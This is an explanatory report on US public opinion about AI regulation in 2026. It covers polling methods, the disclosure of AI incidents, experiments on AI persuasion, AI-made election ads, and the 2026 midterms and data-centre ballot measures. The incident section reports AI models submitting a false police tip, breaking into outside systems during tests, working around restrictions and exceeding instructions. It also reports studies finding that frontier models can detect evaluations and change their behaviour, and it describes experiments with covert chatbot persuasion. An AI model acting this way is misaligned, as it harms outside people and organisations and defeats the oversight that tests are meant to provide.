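Some of the variation probably comes from what each question brings to mind. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) notes that support tends to rise when people learn of specific risks, and the most popular option on the list mentioned biological weapons. But even the least popular option was favored by more than two to one.

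### Who is asking

The AI Policy Institute is not a neutral pollster. It published its earlier survey of competitive districts, *New Polling* (2026), with a statement by an AI Policy Network official calling for AI legislation "now". It also recruits respondents from opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Roser left such panels out of his comparison. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its randomly chosen panel the same question, 3% agreed. Careless answers inflate rare opinions most, so they cast more doubt on the institute's 8% for no regulation than on its 78% for standards.

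Polls by sponsors that aren't campaigning on the issue find majorities at least as large. Verasight, a survey company that paid for its own poll, questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, a week after the institute's poll. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a risky system.

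A poll's sponsor has more influence over which questions people are asked than over how they answer. TechNet (2025), a lobby group for technology executives, announced that 75% of voters wanted a single national policy on AI, while the AI Policy Institute found that only 16% would bar states from regulating it. These findings can both be true. Half of the voters the institute polled would let states act until Congress passes its own law, a position that neither figure shows on its own, and many of them could also have told TechNet that they wanted one national policy.

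### Saying yes, and having no opinion

The AI Policy Institute asked voters to agree or disagree with three statements about control, and between 82% and 86% agreed with each. The most popular was that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. When the same survey asked about oversight in other ways, support never exceeded 78%. Some of the difference may be due to acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever statement one hears, which some people do out of politeness and others because agreeing takes less thought.

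Acquiescence probably explains part of the difference, though the statements also covered different things, and an off switch is hard to oppose. One statement combined two claims, that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody deals with it. Anyone who believed only the first had no good answer.

People may also have no opinion at all. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews. If they had been changing their minds gradually, their answers in 1960 should have resembled those of 1958 more than those of 1956, but they resembled both about equally. Converse concluded that a small minority had firm views and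 that the rest answered more or less at random. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

Christopher Achen objected in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions could produce the same instability in people who do have opinions. Both explanations are reasons for caution about polls on AI, since the subject is unfamiliar and the questions are often vague.

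Verasight's poll has signs of non-attitudes. Supporters and opponents of independent review add up to 100%, so nobody was counted as unsure. When Verasight did offer a way out on related questions, many people took it:

- 33% lacked the information to judge the motives behind the industry's own proposals.
- 35% were not sure whether the government or the companies should have the final say in a dispute over safety.
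- 56% were not familiar enough with a particular dispute to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety.

Annenberg's two surveys allow a rough version of Converse's test, because 1,241 people took part in both. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that people's first answers did not help predict their second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country, almost as high as the 0.66 for how often people used AI, which is a question about behaviour rather than opinion. It was 0.55 for data centres. Converse got roughly 0.3 on power and housing, but over two years instead of four months and with a different measure. Annenberg gave no correlation for its question on regulation, so the best evidence of stability on that question is the total, which barely moved,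 from 65% to 68%.

Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months. Random answers tend to cancel out, so a shift that large probably means people changed their minds. General feelings about AI have moved even further. Napolitan News Service (2026) found registered voters evenly split in March on whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America, at 39% each. "Good" had led by 20 points in July 2025 and by one point in June 2023.

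Random answers also push a poll result towards an even split, so a majority as lopsided as 78% to 8% must include many people who lean that way. The objection that respondents have no real opinion is much stronger against close results, and against questions on which a third of the public is unsure.

### An experiment in seven countries

A conjoint experiment tests what people want without asking them directly. The researcher describes two packages, varies their features at random, asks which package people prefer, and works out from thousands of choices how much each feature mattered. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each proposed regulation had three features:

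- its purpose, either people's safety or technological innovation
- its author, either government authorities or technology firms
- its level, either national or international

That makes eight possible proposals. For each of three fields (the workplace, policing and warfare), people read about the benefits and risks of AI and then compared three pairs of proposals.

A proposal's purpose affected people's choices most. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, choosing safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, and half the safety proposals in those pairs had to lose. When the purposes differed, people chose safety about 60% of the time (solving 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56 for *p*).

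Author and level each made a difference of only about three points. By the same calculation, people preferred government to technology firms by about 53 to 47.

The preference for safety is much weaker here than in Quinnipiac's September poll, which asked about it directly. In that poll, 81% of Americans put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Inattention explains little of the difference. About 39% of Lundgren and Tallberg's participants failed a demanding attention check, but the results were only slightly stronger among those who passed. A likelier reason is that both proposals in every pair were regulations, so choosing innovation did not mean choosing to go without rules.

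The results also varied by country. The second column of the table below gives average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Preferred purpose | Preferred author | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, but within the margin of error | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
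| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety, less strongly | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

Demand for regulation is therefore not limited to countries where people are pessimistic about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. However, the averages in the table may be too high because they come from an agree-or-disagree question, and some respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says.

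Lundgren and Tallberg also checked for order effects, which occur when people answer differently depending on what they see first. People chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time, whatever it contained. Random assignment cancels that out, since every feature came first equally often. Across the three rounds, one for each subject, people's preference for safety stayed about the same. Their preference for government over technology firms was four points stronger in the second round, and three points stronger in the third, than in the first. The average effect was only about three points, so people can hardly have cared who wrote the rules in the first round, and they seem to have formed a view as they went along.

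### Safety against competition with China

Voters usually choose caution when asked to weigh it against the risk of China taking the lead in AI, which opponents of strict regulation often cite, but they do so by very different margins. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) also concluded that voters prefer caution, based on a February survey of 1,741 registered voters.

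The margin shrinks when the question suggests that regulation could let China take the lead. In March 2026 Napolitan News Service asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing "strict government regulations that might allow countries like China to become the ...". Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43% and strict regulation for 33%, while 23% were not sure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to call limited regulation the bigger risk, 48% to 42%.

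Fox News asked people to choose between "careful" and "rapid", and 80% chose "careful", which few people would oppose. Napolitan asked them to choose between "strict" and "limited", stated the tradeoff, and let them say they didn't know. Only a plurality of 43% chose "strict". Support for a real law probably depends on which of the two descriptions voters hear more often.

Hardly any of these surveys mention a drawback that people would feel themselves. Quinnipiac's respondents accepted safety standards even if they slowed AI development, but 77% of them wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway, so for them slower development was no sacrifice. A better question would tie the safeguards to higher prices, lost jobs or a delayed medical treatment. Of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about, medical research is the only one where more people expect AI to do good than harm, so a delay there might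 change some minds. Voters could also have to give up something else they want in order to elect a candidate who supports regulation. Registered voters told Fox News in May 2026 that regulating AI was urgent, but saying so does not commit them to vote on it.

### Agreement on rules, not on who writes them

Few Americans want AI companies left without rules, and no poll has found a majority who do, however the question was worded. Most also want the rules to be compulsory and want outsiders to check the companies' models. Gallup found that 72% favour safety tests by independent experts, and Quinnipiac and Verasight found even more support for similar measures.

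Opinion is much less settled on who should write the rules. In Gallup's survey, 54% thought the government should create them and 53% thought companies should do so together, so some people must have chosen both. When the AI Policy Institute made voters pick one, 62% chose the government and 24% chose companies. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought the industry's own proposals were mainly for the companies' benefit, and only 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public. Yet only 49% wanted the government to have the final say in disputes over safety.

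Polls disagree on which level of government should act. Annenberg found that 52% of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% wanted the states to, while a third were unsure. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by one of the groups now suing the AI companies, reports that voters trust the states over the federal government by more than three to one. Whom people trust and whom they want to lead are different questions, but a public with settled views would not answer them so differently.

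The public does not clearly trust either party more on AI. According to Labow, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

Politicians therefore have a lot of room to decide what the standards require. Mandatory standards could mean requiring companies to publish their test results or to get a licence before training a model, and these would constrain companies very differently. The 78% who prefer standards to no regulation have not said which they want, or what they would give up to get it.

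## What can the public see of AI risks and of what its government does about them?

People who want rules for AI companies need to learn when a company behaves unsafely and when the government allows it. They depend on company staff, officials and journalists to pass on this information, which can be stopped or delayed at any point. For several incidents in 2026, enough dates are public to show where the delays occurred.

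### From the laboratory to the voter

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects tips for Philadelphia's police. The model filled in the page's form, indicating that it might have information about a murder. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip went to the site's spam and never reached the police.

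Anthropic told the police about the bogus tip on 7 October, 81 days after one of its models submitted it, and published a report on its models' behaviour two days later. Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police complained they had heard nothing for months. The tip had been in the website's records, but nobody had a reason to look for it.

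Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of model behaviour, such as exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but it did not publish the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but readers can hardly check this without the names.

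An incident from January took much longer to come out. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The test was supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model online, and nobody at Anthropic noticed.

OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic announced on 30 July that it had found three break-ins. But the search had missed some transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found another break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and published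 its account on 9 September.

At least six months passed before anyone noticed the January break-in, and publication followed less than six weeks later. A legal deadline for reporting incidents could have shortened only the second period, because it would run from when the company discovers what happened. Shortening the first would require making companies search their records sooner.

Governments can also find problems themselves. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in nine of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) eleven weeks later. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. British voters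 could therefore learn that the institute's testing practice was risky, as well as the model.

Once a company or agency discloses something, journalists decide how much of it to pass on. Anthropic's October report included a false murder tip and a model's misuse of link-shortening services, and the tip makes a better story. But Anthropic attributed most of the cases to Claude's tendency to work around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That tendency probably matters more for safety than the tip does. Associated Press mentioned it, but only after the police's statement about grieving families.

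In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 24% of Americans had heard, read or seen little or nothing about AI, similar to the 22% in spring. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, it was 47%. The survey ended on 19 July, before most of these disclosures, so it can't show whether they reached anyone new.

### What companies must disclose, and to whom

Companies publish some of this information under their own policies. Anthropic, for example, issues a document on each new model at release and a risk report every three to six months. A company can change its policy, so voters can rely more on disclosures that the law requires.

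The law is weakest on models that companies use only internally. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain that these models need attention because companies often run them with fewer safeguards and let them read private code or start training runs. Some help to build the next generation of models, so decisions that nobody outside the company can see affect what the public gets later. Customer complaints and researchers' tests provide clues about released models, but outsiders get no clues about an internal model unless it accesses somebody else's computer, as Claude did in Philadelphia.

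Kwon and Casper compared the rules as they stood in January 2026.

| Law | Models used only inside a company | Incident reports | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Within 15 days | No underlying test data, no independent check |
| New York's RAISE Act | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Within 72 hours | The same, and no protection for whistleblowers |
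| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Covered mainly by the company's general safety framework | Required throughout a model's life | Detailed report due only when a model goes on the market |

Both state laws apply to models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let federal regulators demand a model's code and training data, but they could enforce it only against models that a company had released.

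The word "confidential" in the table matters most for voters, because it means the summaries go to California's officials and not to them. Incident reports also go to a state office, which under SB 53 publishes only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. The White House likewise heard more about Anthropic's October cases than the public did. Much of the feedback therefore reaches governments but not the voters who are supposed to judge their performance. If officials read a worrying summary and do nothing, voters may never find out that there was anything to act on.

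Some of this secrecy is justified, since a public list of vulnerable websites would help attackers. Independent evaluators can see confidential material and publish their conclusions, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from METR's November assessment of the company's research. Nuclear regulation goes further, since American plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, as Kwon and Casper note.

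Even full disclosure may not show the public a model's risks if the model behaves differently when tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its maker treats it as a trade secret, so forcing the maker to publish its methods would largely solve the problem. Recent frontier models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, so even honestly reported test results may mislead. This would affect regulators as much as voters. Rost's comparison covers only six cases, all rated by one person.

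### Who is responsible?

Voters also need to know roughly who could have prevented a problem. Pollsters often ask Americans what AI rules they want but seldom test whether they know which rules exist, so the evidence on whether voters know who could have acted is indirect.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, only 1% of respondents were unsure whether the government had regulated AI enough. Many of those who gave an opinion must have been among the 24% who had heard little or nothing about AI. A third of Americans were unsure whether the federal government or the states should lead, including 42% of people who had not used AI in the past month and 28% of heavy users. This suggests that many people have a view of "the government" without a clear idea of which government they mean, although someone could know who is in charge and still be unsure who should be.

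The Philadelphia case shows how hard it is for voters to know which officials, if any, to blame. The city's police complained about the delay, but the city doesn't regulate how Anthropic tests its models. California has a law on reporting serious AI incidents, but a tip that went to spam probably falls below its threshold. Philadelphians also can't vote for the officials who enforce that law. Congress could set a national rule but has not. An annoyed Philadelphian could reasonably blame members of Congress from either party, the president, or only the company.

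Knowing the details matters less to voters who simply want more regulation than there is now, because they can compare both parties' records with that wish. It matters much more to voters who want to reward the politicians who tried to pass regulation, because the failure of a safety bill in Congress doesn't show which senators voted for it and which helped to defeat it.

### Can AI change voters' minds?

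Besides lacking information, voters can receive a lot of information meant to mislead them, which AI is very good at producing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

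| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

AI seems to have won mainly by writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and participants' feeling that their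 partner had lied was only 0.05.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A conversation in the week before an election could therefore matter much more than one months earlier.

Another experiment tested covert persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of one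 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The two experiments are consistent. AI can persuade people who discuss a policy with it, but few people do that unless a researcher pays them. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. But campaigns have started looking for ways to reach people. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes midterm campaigns using AI to exchange text messages with voters, mostly to hear from them but sometimes to persuade them.

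A method that persuades each person only slightly can shift average opinion nearly as much as a stronger one if it reaches more people. Suppose one voter in 20 has a persuasive conversation about AI regulation just before an election, and each moves by 13 points. Average opinion then shifts by about 0.65 points (0.05 × 13). If half of all voters used a chatbot that covertly moved them by one point, average opinion would shift by 0.5 points. This comparison is rough because the experiments measured opinion in different ways.

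Neither shift would threaten the 78% to 8% majority for mandatory standards, but either could matter in a close race or in an argument over what the standards should require, where opinion is less firm. AI regulation is also unusual because the companies that run the chatbots have a direct interest in the outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI developers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. These experiments show no sign that any company has done this, but users would struggle to notice if one did.

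A label might help if it gave people the right information. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told some participants that a chatbot was trying to persuade them. The warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by at least two points on each of the 60 British policy questions in the experiment. A label without that warning made little difference.

### AI-generated election ads

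Campaigns spent far more on AI-generated ads in 2026 than on anything like these conversations. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by 4 September. By mid-October the count had reached 220 ads, and advertisers had spent at least $137 million on them, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

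By the final count, political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms (Deck, 2026). This was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 elections, which implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. The spending mostly measures how widely campaigns showed the ads and does not show whether they changed any votes.

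More than 70% of the AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The true share may be higher, because unlabelled AI ads are harder for researchers to identify than labelled ones. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the missing labels.

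Viewers already know that a political ad is trying to persuade them, so an AI label often adds little. It is most useful when a video shows a candidate doing or saying something they never did or said. Goldin (2026) reported in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that some of the 2026 ads used AI to attack rival candidates and were more obviously fake than others. Few candidates have said enough about AI safety for voters to recognise a fake statement on it.

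## How much does AI count when people vote?

Most Americans want AI companies regulated, but politicians can safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues. Politicians care about salience, which is how much attention people give an issue and how much it affects their votes, as distinct from which side they take. Pollsters measure salience in several ways, and their 2026 figures for AI ranged from less than 1% to 77%.

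### Why the measures disagree

Blue Rose Research, which tests how far political videos increase support for Democrats, ranked AI against other issues. Fox News (2026) asked voters how urgent AI regulation was. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared an October poll by the New York Times and Siena with one by Reuters and Ipsos. After the election, Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked people what had driven their vote. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, gave the result at a Newsweek discussion described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

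| Poll (2026) | What people judged | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, early in the year | The importance of 39 issues | 29th, but up more than any other issue in a year |
| Fox News, 15–18 May | How urgent it is for the government to address AI regulation | 40% "extremely", 37% "very" |
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5%, joint 19th |
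| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1%, the lowest of the options |

Voters could call AI regulation urgent without ranking it against other issues, and ratings of that kind make issues look similarly important. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that 50% of registered voters called the economy "extremely important" at the end of October, only slightly more than the 40% who had called AI regulation extremely urgent in May. But when the New York Times and Siena made people name a single issue, 22% named the economy and fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres. The two ratings used different words and were taken five months apart, but neither difference can explain much of the contrast with the single-issue result.

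Since the 1930s, Gallup has asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. It also has voters rate a list of issues. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led its ratings before the midterms, as Saad reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

An open-ended poll question picks up only what is already on someone's mind, which makes it a good test of what people will think about in the voting booth. But it records only their first concern, so a voter who worries about prices, then health care, then AI is counted the same way as one who worries about prices and has never thought about AI. Somebody who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill will probably answer "the cost of living", and the pollster will record that instead of AI. Hashim and colleagues think AI mostly affects votes indirectly, through worries about bills,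 jobs and corruption.

A ranked list reminds people of issues they would not have brought up. Blue Rose's respondents ranked AI above ten other issues, but the ranking doesn't show by how much. Being the fastest-rising issue also means little by itself, since an issue that hardly anyone mentioned a year earlier can rise quickly because it started so low.

Exit polls come closest to the vote because interviewers question people as they leave the polling station. They usually offer a short list of issues, so people can't choose AI unless it is listed, as it was in Cygnal's poll. People asked after voting may still give a respectable reason instead of the real one, and many would have voted for their usual party whatever the issues were.

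Percentages this small also rest on very few people. In a poll of 1,000 voters, 1% is ten people, and the margin of error is about plus or minus 0.6 points. Hashim and colleagues point out that AI ranked above crime, guns and racism in a New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, which is striking for an issue that affected almost nobody's vote in 2024. But AI was still below 1% in that poll, so a few different answers could have changed the ranking.

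The two polls that asked directly about voting suggest that about 1% of voters, or fewer, decided mainly on AI. Voters were still willing for Congress to act on it. Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after winning, and people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. Voters like these are unlikely to punish a politician for regulating AI, or to reward one much for it.

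### How many votes could AI move?

Suppose a share *s* of voters decides how to vote based on AI alone. Of those voters, a share *p* backs the candidate who favours regulation, a share *q* backs the opponent, and the rest choose neither. If those voters would otherwise have split evenly, AI changes the margin between the two candidates by *s*(*p* − *q*).

In an electorate of 1,000 with *s* = 1%, *p* = 80% and *q* = 10%, ten people base their vote on AI, eight of them for regulation and one against. The pro-regulation candidate gains a lead of seven votes, or 0.7 percentage points. If *s* were 5%, the same split would give 40 votes to five, and the margin would move by 3.5 points.

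Few elections are close enough for 0.7 points to matter. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reported results from the morning after for competitive races in which AI groups had spent money. In five of them, the winning margin ranged from 3.3 to 6.6 points. AI voters would have to make up between 4.7% and 9.4% of the electorate to equal those margins (each margin divided by 0.7). Even at *s* = 5%, AI could have decided only the closest of the five races.

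Assuming an even split overstates the issue's effect. Democrats support AI regulation more than Republicans do, so many people who vote on AI would have picked the Democrat anyway. If AI voters already favoured the pro-regulation candidate by 65% to 25%, the issue only raises that candidate's lead among them from 40 points to 70. At *s* = 1%, that adds 0.3 points to the candidate's overall margin.

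But the formula leaves out everyone who gives AI a little weight. Suppose 30% of voters care somewhat about AI, and it leads one in 50 of them to switch from one candidate to the other. In an electorate of 1,000, that is six people. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 12 votes, or 1.2 points. That is more than the 1% who care most would add, and a poll on people's top issue would miss all six.

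Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a political network that wants stronger AI safeguards, places his hopes in the few voters who care intensely about the issue. Hashim and colleagues quote him as saying that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". They compare AI to gun safety and abortion, which have seldom been most people's main concern but can still swing elections. Intense voters count for more in a primary, where fewer people turn out. If everyone in the 1% votes in a primary with a fifth of November's turnout, they make up 5% of its voters.

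Voters who care about AI can affect who wins only if the candidates differ on it. When both candidates promise to regulate AI, these voters have got what they wanted, but *p* and *q* are about equal, so the margin hardly changes however many of them there are.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

A ballot measure lets people vote on AI without weighing it against health care or taxes. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), citing CNBC, reports 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November. The side opposed to data centres won 40 of them.

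Totaling the results takes some work because a "yes" vote meant a ban on data centers in one town and permission to build them in another. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), an election tracker, sorts the possible outcomes of every measure into "Restrict" and "Allow" so that results can be combined across measures. The tracker covers bans, limits on power use, zoning decisions, agreements with developers, and nonbinding advisory questions.

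In Mills's breakdown of the 41 measures, voters approved 27 that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to get them built. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would also have covered other kinds of development, so the result was not clearly a vote for data centres. Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) goes too far in describing all but one of the measures as decisions to halt, pause or ban data centres, because many places only refused to help one get built.

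The towns weren't a cross-section of the country. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, and a measure tends to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project. Four Ohio towns banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centres. But opposition is widespread elsewhere too. Seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all adults would strongly oppose one, as Jones reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026). In Ohio, a university poll in October found 71% in favour of a temporary ban on new data centres.

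The 40 wins out of 41 and the 1% figure are therefore compatible. People can feel strongly about data centres and vote against one when asked, but still choose their senator based on the price of groceries. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who took part in the Newsweek discussion, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. The same voters would have split along party lines when choosing candidates on the same ballot.

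It is less clear that these were votes about AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes them to anger over utility costs and pollution. Trapnell adds noise, water and the land the buildings take up. Persily thought wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings. Buchanan's focus groups provide some support for this, as people called the buildings "soulless" and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When Buchanan told participants that data centres also run services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, they replied that those were already working fine.

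None of this is a demand for safer models. A resident who wants lower bills would be satisfied if the company built its data centre in the next state, where it could train the same system.

### What candidates told voters

Some candidates did run on AI itself. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and proposed a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, also picked out two House candidates who had written state AI laws, Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California. A third House candidate, Matt Little in Minnesota, wanted a national ban on building data centres. An advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction.

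Most campaigns focused more on household costs. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the sitting Republican senator, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won, but Democrats also won in many states where nobody used that line.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress or governor, and counted 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. The advertisements' most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, used search terms that included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online" but not "artificial intelligence". Its count would therefore include an advertisement about protecting children on social media but might miss one about dangerous AI models.

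Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so many independent campaigns must have found that this one worked. That is reasonable evidence of what strategists believed. Hashim and colleagues report that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime. They also looked at the web pages where the Democrats' House campaign committee suggests messages to outside groups, because it is not allowed to coordinate with them directly. Those pages mentioned AI and data centres in nearly half of the key races.

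Blue Rose tested this more directly by showing people more than 1,000 videos between January 2025 and March 2026 and measuring how much each one raised support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI did better than those on any other topic. Blue Rose's example promised a guaranteed job to anyone who loses work to AI, paid for by corporations and billionaires. A candidate could win votes with such a message without learning anything about what voters think of testing frontier models. A survey also measures a video's effect just after people have watched all of it, and few voters watch a whole political advertisement.

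Voters could tell the parties apart on data centres. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reported Newsweek's scores for every member of Congress, from 1 for a sceptic of AI to 5 for a booster. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. The scores on AI as a whole were much more mixed, so a voter who cared about safety rules had to look up the individual candidate.

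### What the AI money bought

Two networks of super PACs tried to influence how Congress will treat AI. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, much of it from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Its rival is Carson's Public First. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and the company has given millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money goes towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

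AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, but little of it went to the races that decided control of Congress. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate.

Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him, and Public First spent even more to help him. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The result was therefore not a clear win for the industry. Because voters who cared about AI safety had two candidates to choose from, the most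 expensive House primary of the year gave little evidence of how many such voters there were.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with more than $20 million unspent. The results below cover competitive races that Sataua reported.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) from a Leading the Future group and a pro-data-centre group | Annie Andrews (D) | 4.4 points |
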